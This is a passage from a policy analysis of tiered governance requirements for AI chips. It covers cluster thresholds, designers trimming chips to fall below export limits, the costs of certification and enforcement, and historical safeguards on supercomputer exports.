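Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough idea of how much a fixed set might achieve. If eight sites lose a factor of 1.5, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate, then *N* sites lose a factor of about *N*^0.195. Suppose H200s came in pods of 256, with links between pods so slow that the pods could synchronise only rarely. Without any loss, the 10²⁶ run would take 114 pods. Adding pods to make up for the loss increases the loss further, so the run would need about 360 pods, or 92,000 chips, roughly triple the number needed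 without the restriction. That would deter some buyers, but a rich government could still afford it, and better training methods would reduce the effect.

The same restriction would hurt ordinary developers. By this estimate, a company like Mistral AI would need about 80% more chips to do the work of 3,000 freely connected H200s. An adjustable cap would suit this band better than a fixed set, because the regulator could approve a larger group of connected chips for a developer that agreed to inspections or supplied other records of its use. But networking limits built into chips are still speculative, and the H200s already in service don't have them. Ansari rates networking limits as near-term when they are applied to the equipment that connects a cluster instead of to the chips.

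### Counting the whole cluster

A rule can also set its threshold by the size of the cluster. Besides its reporting threshold for models, the revoked 2023 US executive order covered clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. At 16 bits, about 101,000 H200s have that capacity. A cluster of 29,200 H200s could have reached the order's model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days while staying far below the cluster trigger. The networking condition was also easy to avoid, like the interconnect test in the 2022 export rule, because Google's four-region run used connections at most a twentieth as fast as the order's 100-gigabit threshold.

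It would be safer to ignore the connections and add up the chips:

*A* = Σ (*n*ᵢ × TPPᵢ)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of chips of type *i* that an owner controls. The 10²⁶ run in the table needs a total of about 460 million, whichever chips supply it. A trigger at a tenth of that would cover an owner with about 1,300 B200s, 2,900 H200s or 20,000 H20s, or an equivalent mixture. Replacing strong chips with weaker ones would no longer help, since the total stays the same.

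A cluster trigger can require an owner to register, keep usage records, accept inspections or switch on counters already in the chips, but it can't add hardware to chips the owner already has. If it applies at purchase, it can also require features in the chips themselves. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests this for exports to less trusted countries, where a buyer could exceed a low limit only with chips certified as highly secure.

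Nuclear security rules have long depended on both the type and the quantity of material. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material uses these to sort material into categories, with the strictest protection for Category I.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
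| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |

US nuclear regulations handle mixtures by counting each gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams of uranium-235 and applying the strictest rules when the sum reaches 5,000 grams. A site with 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium has a sum of 5,500 grams, so the strictest rules apply, although neither material would reach the threshold on its own. Adding up the TPP of every chip in a mixed cluster gives a single total in the same way.

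The comparison fails because chips at different sites can train one model, whereas the material for a bomb has to be brought together. A regulator can therefore add up bomb material site by site, but it has to add up all the chips an owner controls, including those its subsidiaries hold and those it rents. An owner's total is much harder to check, because the owner can divide its chips among companies that appear to be unrelated.

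Registering large installations would help with this. Aarne and Petrie propose registers of both chips and data centres, with random visits to check that no chip is part of a powerful undeclared cluster. If this oversight proved weak, they would tighten the limit on the size of clusters without built-in controls. They leave open what should count as a data centre, which matters because a cluster can be split across sites. The 29,200 H200s in the table draw 20 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide in one place. Split across 20 sites, they would draw about 1 megawatt per site, and a register that covered only very large buildings would miss them. Weaker chips would be easier to find because H20s would need almost four times as much power for the same run.

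The regulator also needs a way to count the chips. The running example requires no identity on chips with a TPP below 4,800, so 20,000 H20s could cross the cluster trigger without being counted in a registry. Sales records would fill part of this gap until the chips were resold. Requiring identity on data-centre chips well below 4,800 would work better, and it would cost little for chips like the H20 that already support attestation.

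## How chip designers respond to tier boundaries

A designer can avoid a tier's features by making a chip slightly slower. In the running example, a chip with a TPP of 21,500 needs three more features than one at 20,900. Few customers would care about a 3% difference in speed. The designer's choice depends on which would cost more, the lost speed or the features.

### A model of the choice

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice. Suppose a designer has a preferred TPP, the one that would earn the most per chip if there were no rule. Stopping *d* points short of it loses *a·d²*/2 dollars per chip, so small reductions are almost free and large ones are expensive. Crossing the boundary costs *F* dollars per chip, for the extra features. The designer stops below the boundary if

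*a·d²*/2 < *F*, which means *d* < √(2*F*/*a*)

Designers therefore build every chip whose preferred TPP is within √(2*F*/*a*) above the boundary just below it instead. Economists call the resulting pile-up bunching.

Suppose *a* is $0.0004 and the full set of features costs $800 per chip. With a single cutoff at 4,800, the distance is √(2 × 800 / 0.0004) = 2,000 points. The graduated rule splits the $800 into $200 at 4,800 and $600 at 21,000.

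| | Single cutoff | Two boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred TPPs that designers reduce | 4,800 to 6,800 | 4,800 to 5,800, and 21,000 to about 22,700 |
| Total width of those ranges | 2,000 | About 2,730 |
| Average reduction per affected design | 1,000 points | About 730 points |
| Average loss per affected chip | $267 | $151 |
| Preferred TPPs above 4,800 that escape every feature | 4,800 to 6,800 | 4,800 to 5,800 |

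If preferred designs are evenly spread, the total performance given up is the same under both rules, because the loss at each boundary is proportional to *F*/*a* and the *F*s have the same sum. The graduated rule affects over a third more designs, but each gives up less. Chips that bunch just under 21,000 also have device identity and attestation, whereas those that bunch under a single cutoff have no governance features.

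The equal totals depend on *a* being the same at both boundaries, which is doubtful. A cut of 1,000 points is 21% of 4,800 but less than 5% of 21,000. If the same percentage cut costs the same number of dollars at both boundaries, the upper range extends to about 28,600. If the cost of a percentage cut rises in proportion to TPP, because faster chips sell for more, the range ends near 24,600. In both cases, designers give up more performance under the graduated rule than under the single cutoff.

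Real designs aren't evenly spread either. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so by the model's numbers Nvidia would lose about $50 by slowing it to 4,800 and save $200. The B200 is 15,000 points above the upper boundary. Slowing it that much would cost $45,000, more than the chip is worth, so Nvidia would add the features.

*F* also depends on how many chips a company sells. If the upper-tier features need $30 million of engineering and little else, they cost $600 per chip for a company that sells 50,000 chips and $30 for one that sells a million. The smaller company therefore has a much stronger reason to stay below the boundary. At $30 per chip, only designs within about 390 points of the boundary would bunch below it.

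### Chips redesigned for China

Export controls provide the clearest examples of designers fitting AI chips to thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia modified chips for Chinese buyers after each new restriction. The table also includes the RTX 4090D, a gaming card that follows the same pattern.

| Date | Chip | Limit it met | What Nvidia cut | What it kept |
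|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2022 | A800, based on the A100 | Links below 600 GB/s | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | Arithmetic speed, memory |
| March 2023 | H800, based on the H100 | Links below 600 GB/s | Links, by about half | Arithmetic speed for AI, memory |
| Nov. 2023 | H20, based on the H100 | TPP below 2,400, density below 3.2 | TPP, from about 15,800 to 2,370 | Fast links, high-bandwidth memory |
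| Nov. 2023 | L20 | Density below 3.2 | Arithmetic speed | Memory capacity |
| Nov. 2023 | L2 | TPP below 1,600 | Arithmetic speed | Memory capacity |
| Dec. 2023 | RTX 4090D, based on the RTX 4090 | TPP below 4,800 | TPP, from about 5,300 to 4,700 | Memory capacity |
| 2025 (planned) | B30, based on a Blackwell workstation chip | Licence requirement for the H20 and equivalents | High-bandwidth memory, in favour of a slower type | Ability to link several chips |

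Nvidia responded to export rules by reducing the specifications they measured and keeping nearly everything else. It escaped the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips. *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* (*Tom's Hardware*) describes the resulting H800 as only a minor step down from the H100. When BIS replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, Nvidia restored the link speed and reduced computing performance.

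The H20's low TPP matters much less for running trained models than for training them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that the H20 ran large language models over 20% faster than the H100, and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. By Nvidia's ratings, the L20's density is about 3.1, just under the 3.2 limit, and the L2's TPP is about 1,540, just under the floor of 1,600.

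These changes took little time. Nvidia told reporters that the A800 entered production in the third quarter of 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, before BIS published its rule that October. The A800's limit was in the hardware. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes Nvidia's assurance that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

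BIS was slower to respond. The A800 was on sale for about a year before the revised rule covered it. The H800 was available for nearly seven months, according to IFP, a think tank, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that made it famous. The H20 was sold without restriction from its launch until April 2025. A similar delay would undermine a feature requirement for longer, because every chip sold in the meantime would lack the required hardware, which nobody could add later.

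AMD also designed chips to fall just below the limits, and Intel likewise made a version of its Gaudi 2 for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the Chinese memory maker ChangXin got its chips below the October 2022 thresholds by recalculating their features. A regulator therefore has to check how a company calculates its chips' features as well as the chips themselves.

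Nvidia followed a different strategy with the B30A, a later chip planned for Chinese customers. According to Jon Peddie Research, it would have had a single die with about half the computing power of the B300. Half the B300's TPP is about 30,000, more than six times the 4,800 limit, so the chip would have needed a licence. Jon Peddie Research says the single die ensures compliance with the export thresholds, but the reduction looks more like an attempt to make approval politically easier.

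### Avoiding a ban and avoiding a feature

Feature requirements will not necessarily lead to more chips like the H20, which Nvidia designed to reach customers it could not otherwise supply. When the United States required licences for the H20 and AMD's MI308 in April 2025, Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion and AMD at $800 million, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. By contrast, a designer whose chip crosses a feature boundary can still sell it and only has to pay for the features.

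In the model, a ban makes *F* equal to the whole profit on a sale. If that profit is $20,000, designers will cut up to 10,000 points to get below the boundary, compared with 2,000 for an $800 set of features. The H100 was about 11,000 points above the 4,800 boundary, so even by this rough calculation, a ban could plausibly lead to a very deep cut, while an $800 cost would not.

How designers respond also depends on where a requirement applies. Nvidia could sell a weakened chip in China and the full version everywhere else, so the cut didn't hurt its sales in other markets. If a feature requirement applied to all sales, a designer who slowed a chip to avoid it would be selling the slower chip to every customer, and a rival might offer a faster one with the required features.

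Weakening an existing chip also saves a designer little on hardware features. The H20 uses cut-down H100 silicon. If the H100 had contained a usage meter, the H20's silicon would have contained one too, and Nvidia would have saved only the cost of testing the meter and running the service behind it. A designer avoids the cost of developing a meter only if no chip made from the same silicon is above the boundary.

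*F* includes whatever buyers would pay to avoid the features, which might be much more than the features cost to make. A company that doesn't want a regulator to see when it trains a model might pay thousands of dollars more for an unmetered chip. A foreign government might refuse to let its companies buy metered chips at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 soon after the United States approved its sale, and then effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip. If buyers reject a feature at any price, designers have nearly as strong a reason to stay below the boundary as they would if chips above it were banned.

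The RTX 4090D is an intermediate case. Under the 2023 rule, Nvidia could have used the notification procedure to sell the original RTX 4090 in China. Instead, it designed the 4090D with about 11% less TPP. Nvidia probably accepted such a substantial cut to avoid the risk of a refusal as well as the paperwork, since officials could have used the review to stop a sale.

### Japanese cars at weight thresholds

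Better evidence on ordinary regulatory costs comes from Japanese cars. Japan sets a fuel-economy target for each weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. Under the standard in force until 2010, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car weighing just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car weighing 1,520 kilograms. A maker could lower a car's target by nearly a fifth by adding a few kilograms.

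Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured how manufacturers responded. The details here come from their 2014 working paper. Their data cover every new vehicle sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year, with weights recorded to the nearest 10 kilograms. They estimated the effect in four steps:

1. They counted the versions in each 10-kilogram band.
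2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands that begin at a threshold.
3. They treated the excess above the curve at each threshold as cars that manufacturers had made heavier.
4. They assumed that these cars came from the weight class immediately below, and adjusted the curve to keep the total number of cars the same.

They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. There were 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted at 1,520 kilograms, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. The strongest evidence that the weight classes caused these clusters came after the government introduced new classes in 2009, when the clusters moved to the new thresholds.

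The 10% figure is a share of car versions, not of sales. The share of sales could be higher. A later study by Nakamura and Nakayama, using data from 2005 to 2021, found that cars adjusted to pass a threshold gained 31% in relative market share. The 110-kilogram figure may be too low, because the method assumes that no car moved up more than one class.

The subsidy was closer in size to the cost of a chip feature than to the value of a banned market. From 2009, buyers received about $1,000 for a car that met the new target for its weight, or $700 for a very small one. Ito and Sallee found that makers usually modified the cars that gained this subsidy so that their weight was just above a threshold. The fleet-wide standard used the same weight thresholds, so it also gave makers a reason to do this. Even so, designers of complicated products evidently change them for sums like the $800 in the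 model.

Chip designers may respond less strongly than carmakers, for two reasons. First, adding weight to a car is easy and many buyers don't mind it, whereas speed is the main thing buyers of AI chips pay for. Second, Ito and Sallee mention more mixed evidence from rules that exempt small firms. One study found that livestock farms shrank to stay below a regulatory threshold, while another found that firms moved to less regulated places but saw no evidence that they changed their size.

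The harm would also differ. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people, so the Japanese thresholds worked against the policy's aim. Ito and Sallee estimate that the added danger costs roughly $1 billion a year. A chip slowed to 20,900 wastes some of its design capacity, but it also supplies less computing to anyone training a large model. For a regulator concerned about large training runs, the serious loss is that the chip has no meter.

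Economists' remedy for cars, a single standard with tradable credits, would not work for chips. Ito and Sallee's simulations favour this approach, which lets makers that beat the target sell their surplus to makers that miss it. Weight-based rules cost twice as much, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018). Trading suits fuel economy because only total fuel use matters, but an extra-secure key on one chip does not help an inspector identify another chip that has none.

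### Using several measures

The simplest response to the H20 is to add a limit on what Nvidia left intact, such as memory bandwidth. Suppose a chip exceeds both a TPP limit and a memory-bandwidth limit, getting below each would cost $500 per chip, and the required governance features would cost $800 per chip. If the rule has only one of these limits, the designer gets below it and saves $300 per chip. If exceeding either limit triggers the tier, the designer would have to spend $1,000 per chip to get below both, so it includes the features.

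Such a rule still leaves room for small adjustments to chips that barely exceed both limits. The Japanese subsidy, which depended on both weight and fuel economy, gives an idea of what to expect. Most of the cars that qualified had become more fuel-efficient, as the government wanted, but also heavier.

Using more measures also brings in more products that nobody redesigned to avoid the rules. When BIS removed the link-speed condition to catch the A800 and H800, the change also blocked Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 and AMD's MI250X and MI300, according to SemiAnalysis. That might be acceptable if the requirement is a cheap feature such as attestation, but it could be very expensive if the requirement is an interconnect restriction.

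Adding metrics also makes a rule harder to follow. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that others would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS rejected the first point but simplified the calculations anyway. Total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth are probably enough for most tiers, with performance density added where splitting a chip is a concern. Regulators should add another metric only if it catches an important product that the existing ones miss.

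### Equivalence clauses

A rule can also cover chips just below a limit if they do the same job as chips above it. A June 2026 amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga to the House defence bill takes this approach for exported chips. It would require security mechanisms, such as location checks or inspections, for products in the existing export-control classes and for "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". On its face, that wording could cover a redesigned chip without a new threshold.

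Equivalence is hard to judge because it depends on the task. The H20 is close to the H100 for running models but far below it for training them. Under a graduated rule, officials would also have to decide which tier's chips the product resembles. They would struggle to apply the clause consistently without naming a task for each tier, such as training for the tier that requires metering or running models for the tier that requires location verification, and publishing a test of performance on that task.

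Officials might also apply the clause too late, deciding that a chip at 20,900 is equivalent to one at 21,000 only after launch, when its maker can no longer add a meter. Huizenga's text largely avoids this problem because it does not require location checks that need physical changes to the chip. A rule that did require such changes would need advance rulings. For example, a designer planning a chip within 10% of a boundary could submit the specifications early and receive a binding answer.

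Huizenga's amendment, like Mast's, excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Officials could stop makers from relabelling powerful chips to qualify by checking who buys them. If data centres bought most units of a chip marketed for gaming, units made later would lose the exemption.

### Rules for cut-down versions

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to guard against chips designed for one market by using more mechanical tests. It relaxes the review only for chips that were already commercially available in the United States. For each product, it also limits the total TPP a company may send to China and Macau to half of what the company has shipped to American customers for domestic use. A special version like the H20 therefore could not qualify unless it also sold in the United States.

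A feature requirement could make every version of a die carry the top tier's hardware if the maker sells any version in that tier. The A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090D all use the same dies as stronger products, so this rule would have covered each of them if its stronger counterpart had been in the top tier. The added cost would be small because the die would already contain the hardware.

Makers would object that they often sell partly faulty dies as slower products, and that the test would put unnecessary features in many of them. A reasonable compromise is to require the hardware to be present and working but to activate only the features required at the chip's actual speed. If the owner or a later firmware update restored the missing speed, the other features would switch on. A maker could still avoid the higher tier's requirements by designing a separate chip for the lower tier, but that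 costs far more than disabling part of an existing one.

The test needs a definition of "the same die", since a designer could make trivial changes and call the result new. Two dies could count as the same if they share most of their circuit layout. The factory could confirm this, since it holds the layout files for both.

### Smaller cost steps

Splitting a large cost into smaller steps weakens the incentive to bunch at each boundary but creates more boundaries. Suppose the regulator divides the model's $800 equally among four well-separated boundaries. Designs up to 1,000 points above each boundary would bunch just below it, so the combined range affected would be 4,000 points, twice that of the single cutoff. If designs are evenly spread, the total performance given up stays the same, but designers' combined losses from these cuts fall by half because smaller cuts lose less money per point.

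Japan's new weight classes are an imperfect test of whether smaller steps between tiers reduce bunching at the thresholds. Most of the old classes were 250 kilograms wide, while the new ones are about 120, and the fuel-economy target changes less from one class to the next. According to the tables in Ito and Sallee's working paper, the excess car versions at the thresholds add up to about 10% of all versions in 2001–2008 and about 6% in 2009–2013. The average added weight fell from 110 kilograms to about 59.

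Those figures may overstate the advantage of narrow steps. The method caps the added weight at the width of one class, so narrower classes automatically lower the estimate. Manufacturers also had until 2015 to meet the new standard and may not have redesigned all their cars by 2013. Even so, cars bunched clearly at 12 of the 14 new thresholds.

Chip features are hard to divide finely. A chip either has a secret key or doesn't, for example. But some duties can vary in intensity. Location checks could be monthly for chips just above a boundary and daily for the fastest chips, and meters could likewise go from reporting yearly totals to reporting weekly ones. It makes sense to require the indivisible hardware at a low boundary and increase the duties gradually above it, but only if the hardware is cheap. Nobody has yet shown that a secure meter would be.

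### Placing boundaries in gaps

A boundary distorts only the designs just above it, so the regulator can avoid most bunching by choosing a value that few designs slightly exceed. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and Nvidia's B200 has 36,000. If no other important chip lies between them, the regulator could set the model's $600 boundary anywhere from 21,000 to about 34,200 without giving Nvidia a reason to slow the B200.

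The running example puts the boundary at 21,000, at the very low end of that gap, which gives AMD a strong reason not to make the MI325X any faster. A boundary at 28,000 would leave room for a faster version, but new chips between 21,000 and 28,000 would then have no meters, and they could be useful for training.

The lower boundary of 4,800 is badly placed for gaming cards, as with the RTX 4090D. Exempting consumer cards would remove that problem and let the regulator raise the boundary to just below the H100 and H200, which are at about 15,800. But the regulator shouldn't raise it that far, because cheap features such as identity are valuable on weaker data-centre chips too.

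Gaps also close, as this one would have with the B30A, and designers can aim for any value once they know the boundary. A regulator has the best chance of using a gap if it announces the boundary when the next generation's designs are nearly final, then gives makers enough time to add the hardware to the generation after that. Makers would still know the boundary when designing the later chips, so the regulator should review it with each generation and publish in advance the method for moving it. A fixed review date would at least prevent designers from relying on the same gap for several generations.

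## What extra tiers cost to design, certify and enforce

If mid-range chips share a design with top-tier products, exempting them from the most demanding features saves little silicon. The exemption should still save money, mostly on testing, certification and inspection.

### One die, several products

Large dies often have manufacturing defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

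*Y* = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 44% of dies the size of the H200's would be flawless. Makers therefore design in more processing blocks than they need and switch off the faulty ones. The full design behind the H100 has 144 blocks, of which the fastest version uses 132. The H20 uses 78.

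After testing a die, the maker usually fixes these limits by blowing fuses, tiny links in the silicon that an electric current changes permanently. The fuses determine which blocks work when the chip starts. Makers can also set limits in firmware, which is easier to change but easier to defeat.

In the running example, the lower boundary separates the H20 and RTX 4090D from stronger products that use the same dies, so exempting the two weaker products would not remove any circuitry from their dies. At the upper boundary, the H200 and B200 use different dies, so Nvidia could leave a usage meter out of the H200's design. A mid-range product made by disabling part of a B200 would still have the meter on its die.

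Leaving the security circuits for metering out of mid-range chips would save little. Petrie estimates that these circuits would take up at most 0.5% of a large chip. If a silicon wafer costs $17,000 and holds 60 dies, each die costs about $280, and leaving out the circuits saves about $1.40. If a separate design without them cost an extra $30 million, the maker would have to sell about 21 million mid-range chips to recover the money.

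### Switching features on by tier

A maker could instead put the same hardware in every chip and activate each tier's features with fuses or firmware.

| | Separate dies | One die, tier set by fuses | One die, tier set by firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused circuits in mid-range chips | None | Yes | Yes |
| Extra work for each tier | New layout and manufacturing masks | Testing each setting | Testing each setting and every update |
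| Adding a feature after sale | Impossible in hardware | Possible only if the maker leaves spare fuses | Possible |
| Likely way to cheat | Pool many mid-range chips | Obtain chips before the factory sets the fuses | Load altered or leaked firmware |

Nvidia's experience with cryptocurrency mining shows how a software limit can fail. In 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that unlocked most of the later cards with similar limiters. A usage meter could attract much better-funded attackers than these limiters did.

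Fuses are safer if further changes can only make a chip slower or add features. The chip should not start until the factory has set its tier, so that a stolen, unprogrammed chip is useless. If the maker needs to change the tier later, the chip could require signatures from both the maker and the regulator, and report its current tier in every attestation.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), from the US Congress's audit office, recommended studying a similar safeguard for high-performance computers, the supercomputers and large servers of the 1990s. It proposed examining whether to control each machine based on the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to, and whether to physically modify exported machines to block upgrades. The Commerce and Defense Departments studied other options but not these two.

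If governance features can be turned on after sale, a regulator can lower a tier boundary without replacing chips. But the buyer of a mid-range chip then owns an inactive meter that someone else could turn on, and some foreign buyers might distrust it almost as much as an active one.

Handling each tier separately in the factory would also add cost. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that the chipmaker Infineon studied programming and testing chips in isolated secure rooms. Doing so would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5, partly because the subcontractor required minimum quantities and payment for the room's full capacity. An extra $3 would hardly matter on a $30,000 AI chip, but a secure line reserved for a low-volume tier could add far more than $3 per chip. Programming all tiers on one line would avoid this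 expense.

### FIPS 140-3 as a graded standard

The US government already grades security hardware under FIPS 140-3, its standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware or software that holds keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they rely on cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information. The standard has four levels, and each builds on the one below.

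| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, self-tests and ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that show tampering, and access according to the user's role |
| 3 | Stronger enclosures, erasure of keys if someone opens a cover, identification of each user, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole module, multi-factor login, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

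Laboratories rate a module in eleven areas, including physical security and key management. The lowest rating sets the overall level, so a strong enclosure can't make up for weak key management.

Buyers choose a level based on how sensitive their data is and how exposed the module is to attackers, not on the module's speed. Sorting security requirements by TPP is weak because it ignores both factors. An H200 in a hostile owner's building may need stronger protection than a faster B200 in a trusted owner's building. If a graduated rule has to use chip speed, level 2 would suit the middle band, where the aim is to leave evidence of tampering for an inspector, and level 3 would suit the top band, where an owner may want to alter a meter.

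To validate a module, a private laboratory tests it, and then a joint US and Canadian government programme reviews the results. In recent years this has often taken one to two years, including long waits for review. Validation costs from tens of thousands of dollars for a simple module to several hundred thousand for complex hardware. A $300,000 validation adds 30 cents per chip if the maker sells a million, but $150 if it sells 2,000.

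For a large maker, the delay is a bigger problem than the fee. Nvidia introduces a new generation of data-centre chips about once a year, so a two-year validation could end after the successor has gone on sale. The programme lets makers validate a security block inside a chip and reuse much of the evidence when they move the block to another design. A regulator could rely on this for identity and attestation, but metering and location features would need separate tests, because FIPS 140-3 does not check whether a meter counts correctly or a location estimate is accurate.

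Graduated requirements need not add many tests. If makers could combine five features freely, laboratories would have to test 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The running example allows only three: none, the first two, or all five.

### What officials and cloud operators must know

A customs officer needs to know a chip's model, its tier and the features it should have. A tier label would help with honest shipments but not with smuggling. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a network that allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips. People in US warehouses replaced the maker's labels with a fictitious brand and declared the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". An officer who suspects such a shipment would have to rely on the chip's built-in identity.

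Inspectors need the registry entry and the correct fuse settings and firmware for each model. They also need to know which evidence to request, since an H200, for example, would have no meter to read. Cloud operators need to record which customer used which chips, because one training job can run on both metered and unmetered chips.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 B200s and 4,000 H200s, and only the B200s have meters. The B200s have a combined TPP of 36 million and the H200s about 63 million, so the meters cover 36% of the capacity. The operator's job records would have to account for the rest. A rule should require the operator to keep records for the whole job whenever part of it runs on a top-tier chip.

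Exporters already calculate totals for mixed orders. The Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* requires applicants for AI chip licences to add up the TPP of every chip. For gradual upgrades, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* gives the example of a buyer who adds 140,000 to a computer rated at 69,000 on an older speed measure. The exporter had to apply for a licence for the combined 209,000, which prevented buyers from assembling a fast machine through small purchases.

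### Inspection capacity

Morrison Foerster reports that Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, with several million dollars reserved for semiconductor enforcement. That brought the total to roughly $235 million. BIS has had about 500 to 600 employees in recent years, and they oversee exports of many goods besides chips.

Enforcement costs depend more on the number of sites than on the number of tiers. If 500 data centres each need one visit a year by two inspectors for two days, the visits take 2,000 working days, which is the work of about ten full-time inspectors. If a low tier boundary brings in 5,000 sites, BIS would need about a hundred inspectors, nearly a fifth of its staff, before counting travel or investigations. A graduated rule can avoid this by reserving routine visits for the top tier and checking middle-tier sites remotely, with visits only at random or after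 a suspicious result.

Companies also need more advice when rules have tiers. MeriTalk reports that a GAO audit found BIS was addressing the compliance problems companies had with its chip export rules, which already use several performance measures. A feature requirement would add questions about firmware, certification and the settings of individual chips.

### More features, more points of attack

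Security specialists object that governance features could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Chip Security Act's location checks would put the same mechanism in chips used by U.S. and allied governments, armed forces and critical infrastructure. An attacker who found a flaw in it might be able to locate sensitive systems or disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw even after lawmakers updated the rules.

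The group compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T revealed a serious flaw in the access mechanism in 1994, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that location software can run separately from AI workloads, much as temperature monitoring does. The software could use the secure channels that already carry attestation and would have no access to models or data. The group also points out that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. In Semiconductor Engineering's article, Tao Burga of the think tank IFP similarly distinguishes checking a chip's location from geofencing, which restricts or disables a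 chip outside an approved area. Burga thinks location checks add little exposure but geofencing could create new vulnerabilities.

This reply is convincing for location verification, although any code that handles outside messages and can use the chip's key adds some risk. The reply doesn't work for an interconnect restriction, which necessarily interferes with the workload by slowing or blocking traffic between chips.

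| Feature | What an attacker might gain | Bands exposed in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity and attestation | The ability to impersonate a chip | Middle and top |
| Location verification | The approximate location of a sensitive site | Top |
| Usage metering | The timing and scale of secret work | Top |
| Interconnect restriction | The ability to slow or divide a cluster | Top |

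Graduation therefore keeps the most dangerous failure out of mid-range chips but leaves that risk in the chips that leading AI companies and governments are most likely to use for their most valuable work. So the top tier needs the most thorough security review, even if it contains the fewest chips.

Shared hardware weakens the protection for mid-range chips, because an attacker might activate a dormant circuit. Permanently disabling the circuit with a fuse would be safer than disabling it in firmware, but the regulator could then never switch the feature on. It would also help to make the root of trust as small and simple as possible, as Ruiloba Portilla recommends.

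### Safeguards on high-performance computers

US export rules used to impose many of the same kinds of restriction on fast computers, but relied mainly on people to carry them out. In 1991 the White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, described arrangements with Japan that required strict safeguards against misuse when supercomputers were exported to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern. The two countries defined supercomputers as machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

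*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), grouped countries by risk and gave each group its own speed thresholds. For the group that included China, India and Russia, exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 MTOPS for any user. Officials could then choose from at least 36 safeguards, several of which closely resemble the features in the running example.

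| Safeguard in the 1996 rule | Closest governance feature |
|---|---|
| Usage logs that security staff checked daily and kept for at least a year | Usage metering |
| A monthly limit on processor time | Usage metering with a licence |
| No connection to outside computers without permission | Interconnect restriction |
| One secure building, open to inspection at short notice | Location verification |
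| Control of the operating system by the exporter's staff | Attestation |

The safeguards could require security staff to supervise the computer around the clock and to join the exporter's representatives in certifying each program before it ran at full scale. They could also require an independent consultant to audit the owner every quarter at the owner's expense. The agency's estimates of five minutes per log and half an hour per monthly report covered only the paperwork.

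BIS's later guidance graded these duties. About 90% of licences for the higher-risk group came with a standard safeguard plan. Military users, universities and buyers of especially fast computers would usually need a plan that their own government had certified.

Enforcement fell far short of the rules. A 1997 law required officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to the higher-risk group. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that they had completed 104 of 390 checks from the first year, and only 1 of 191 in China, which did not allow such visits until June 1998. The checks confirmed where a computer was but were of limited help in establishing how it was used. Some exporters avoided licensing by substituting machines below 2,000 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the backlog of inspections reached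 about 700 by January 2002.

### Why officials relaxed the computer rules

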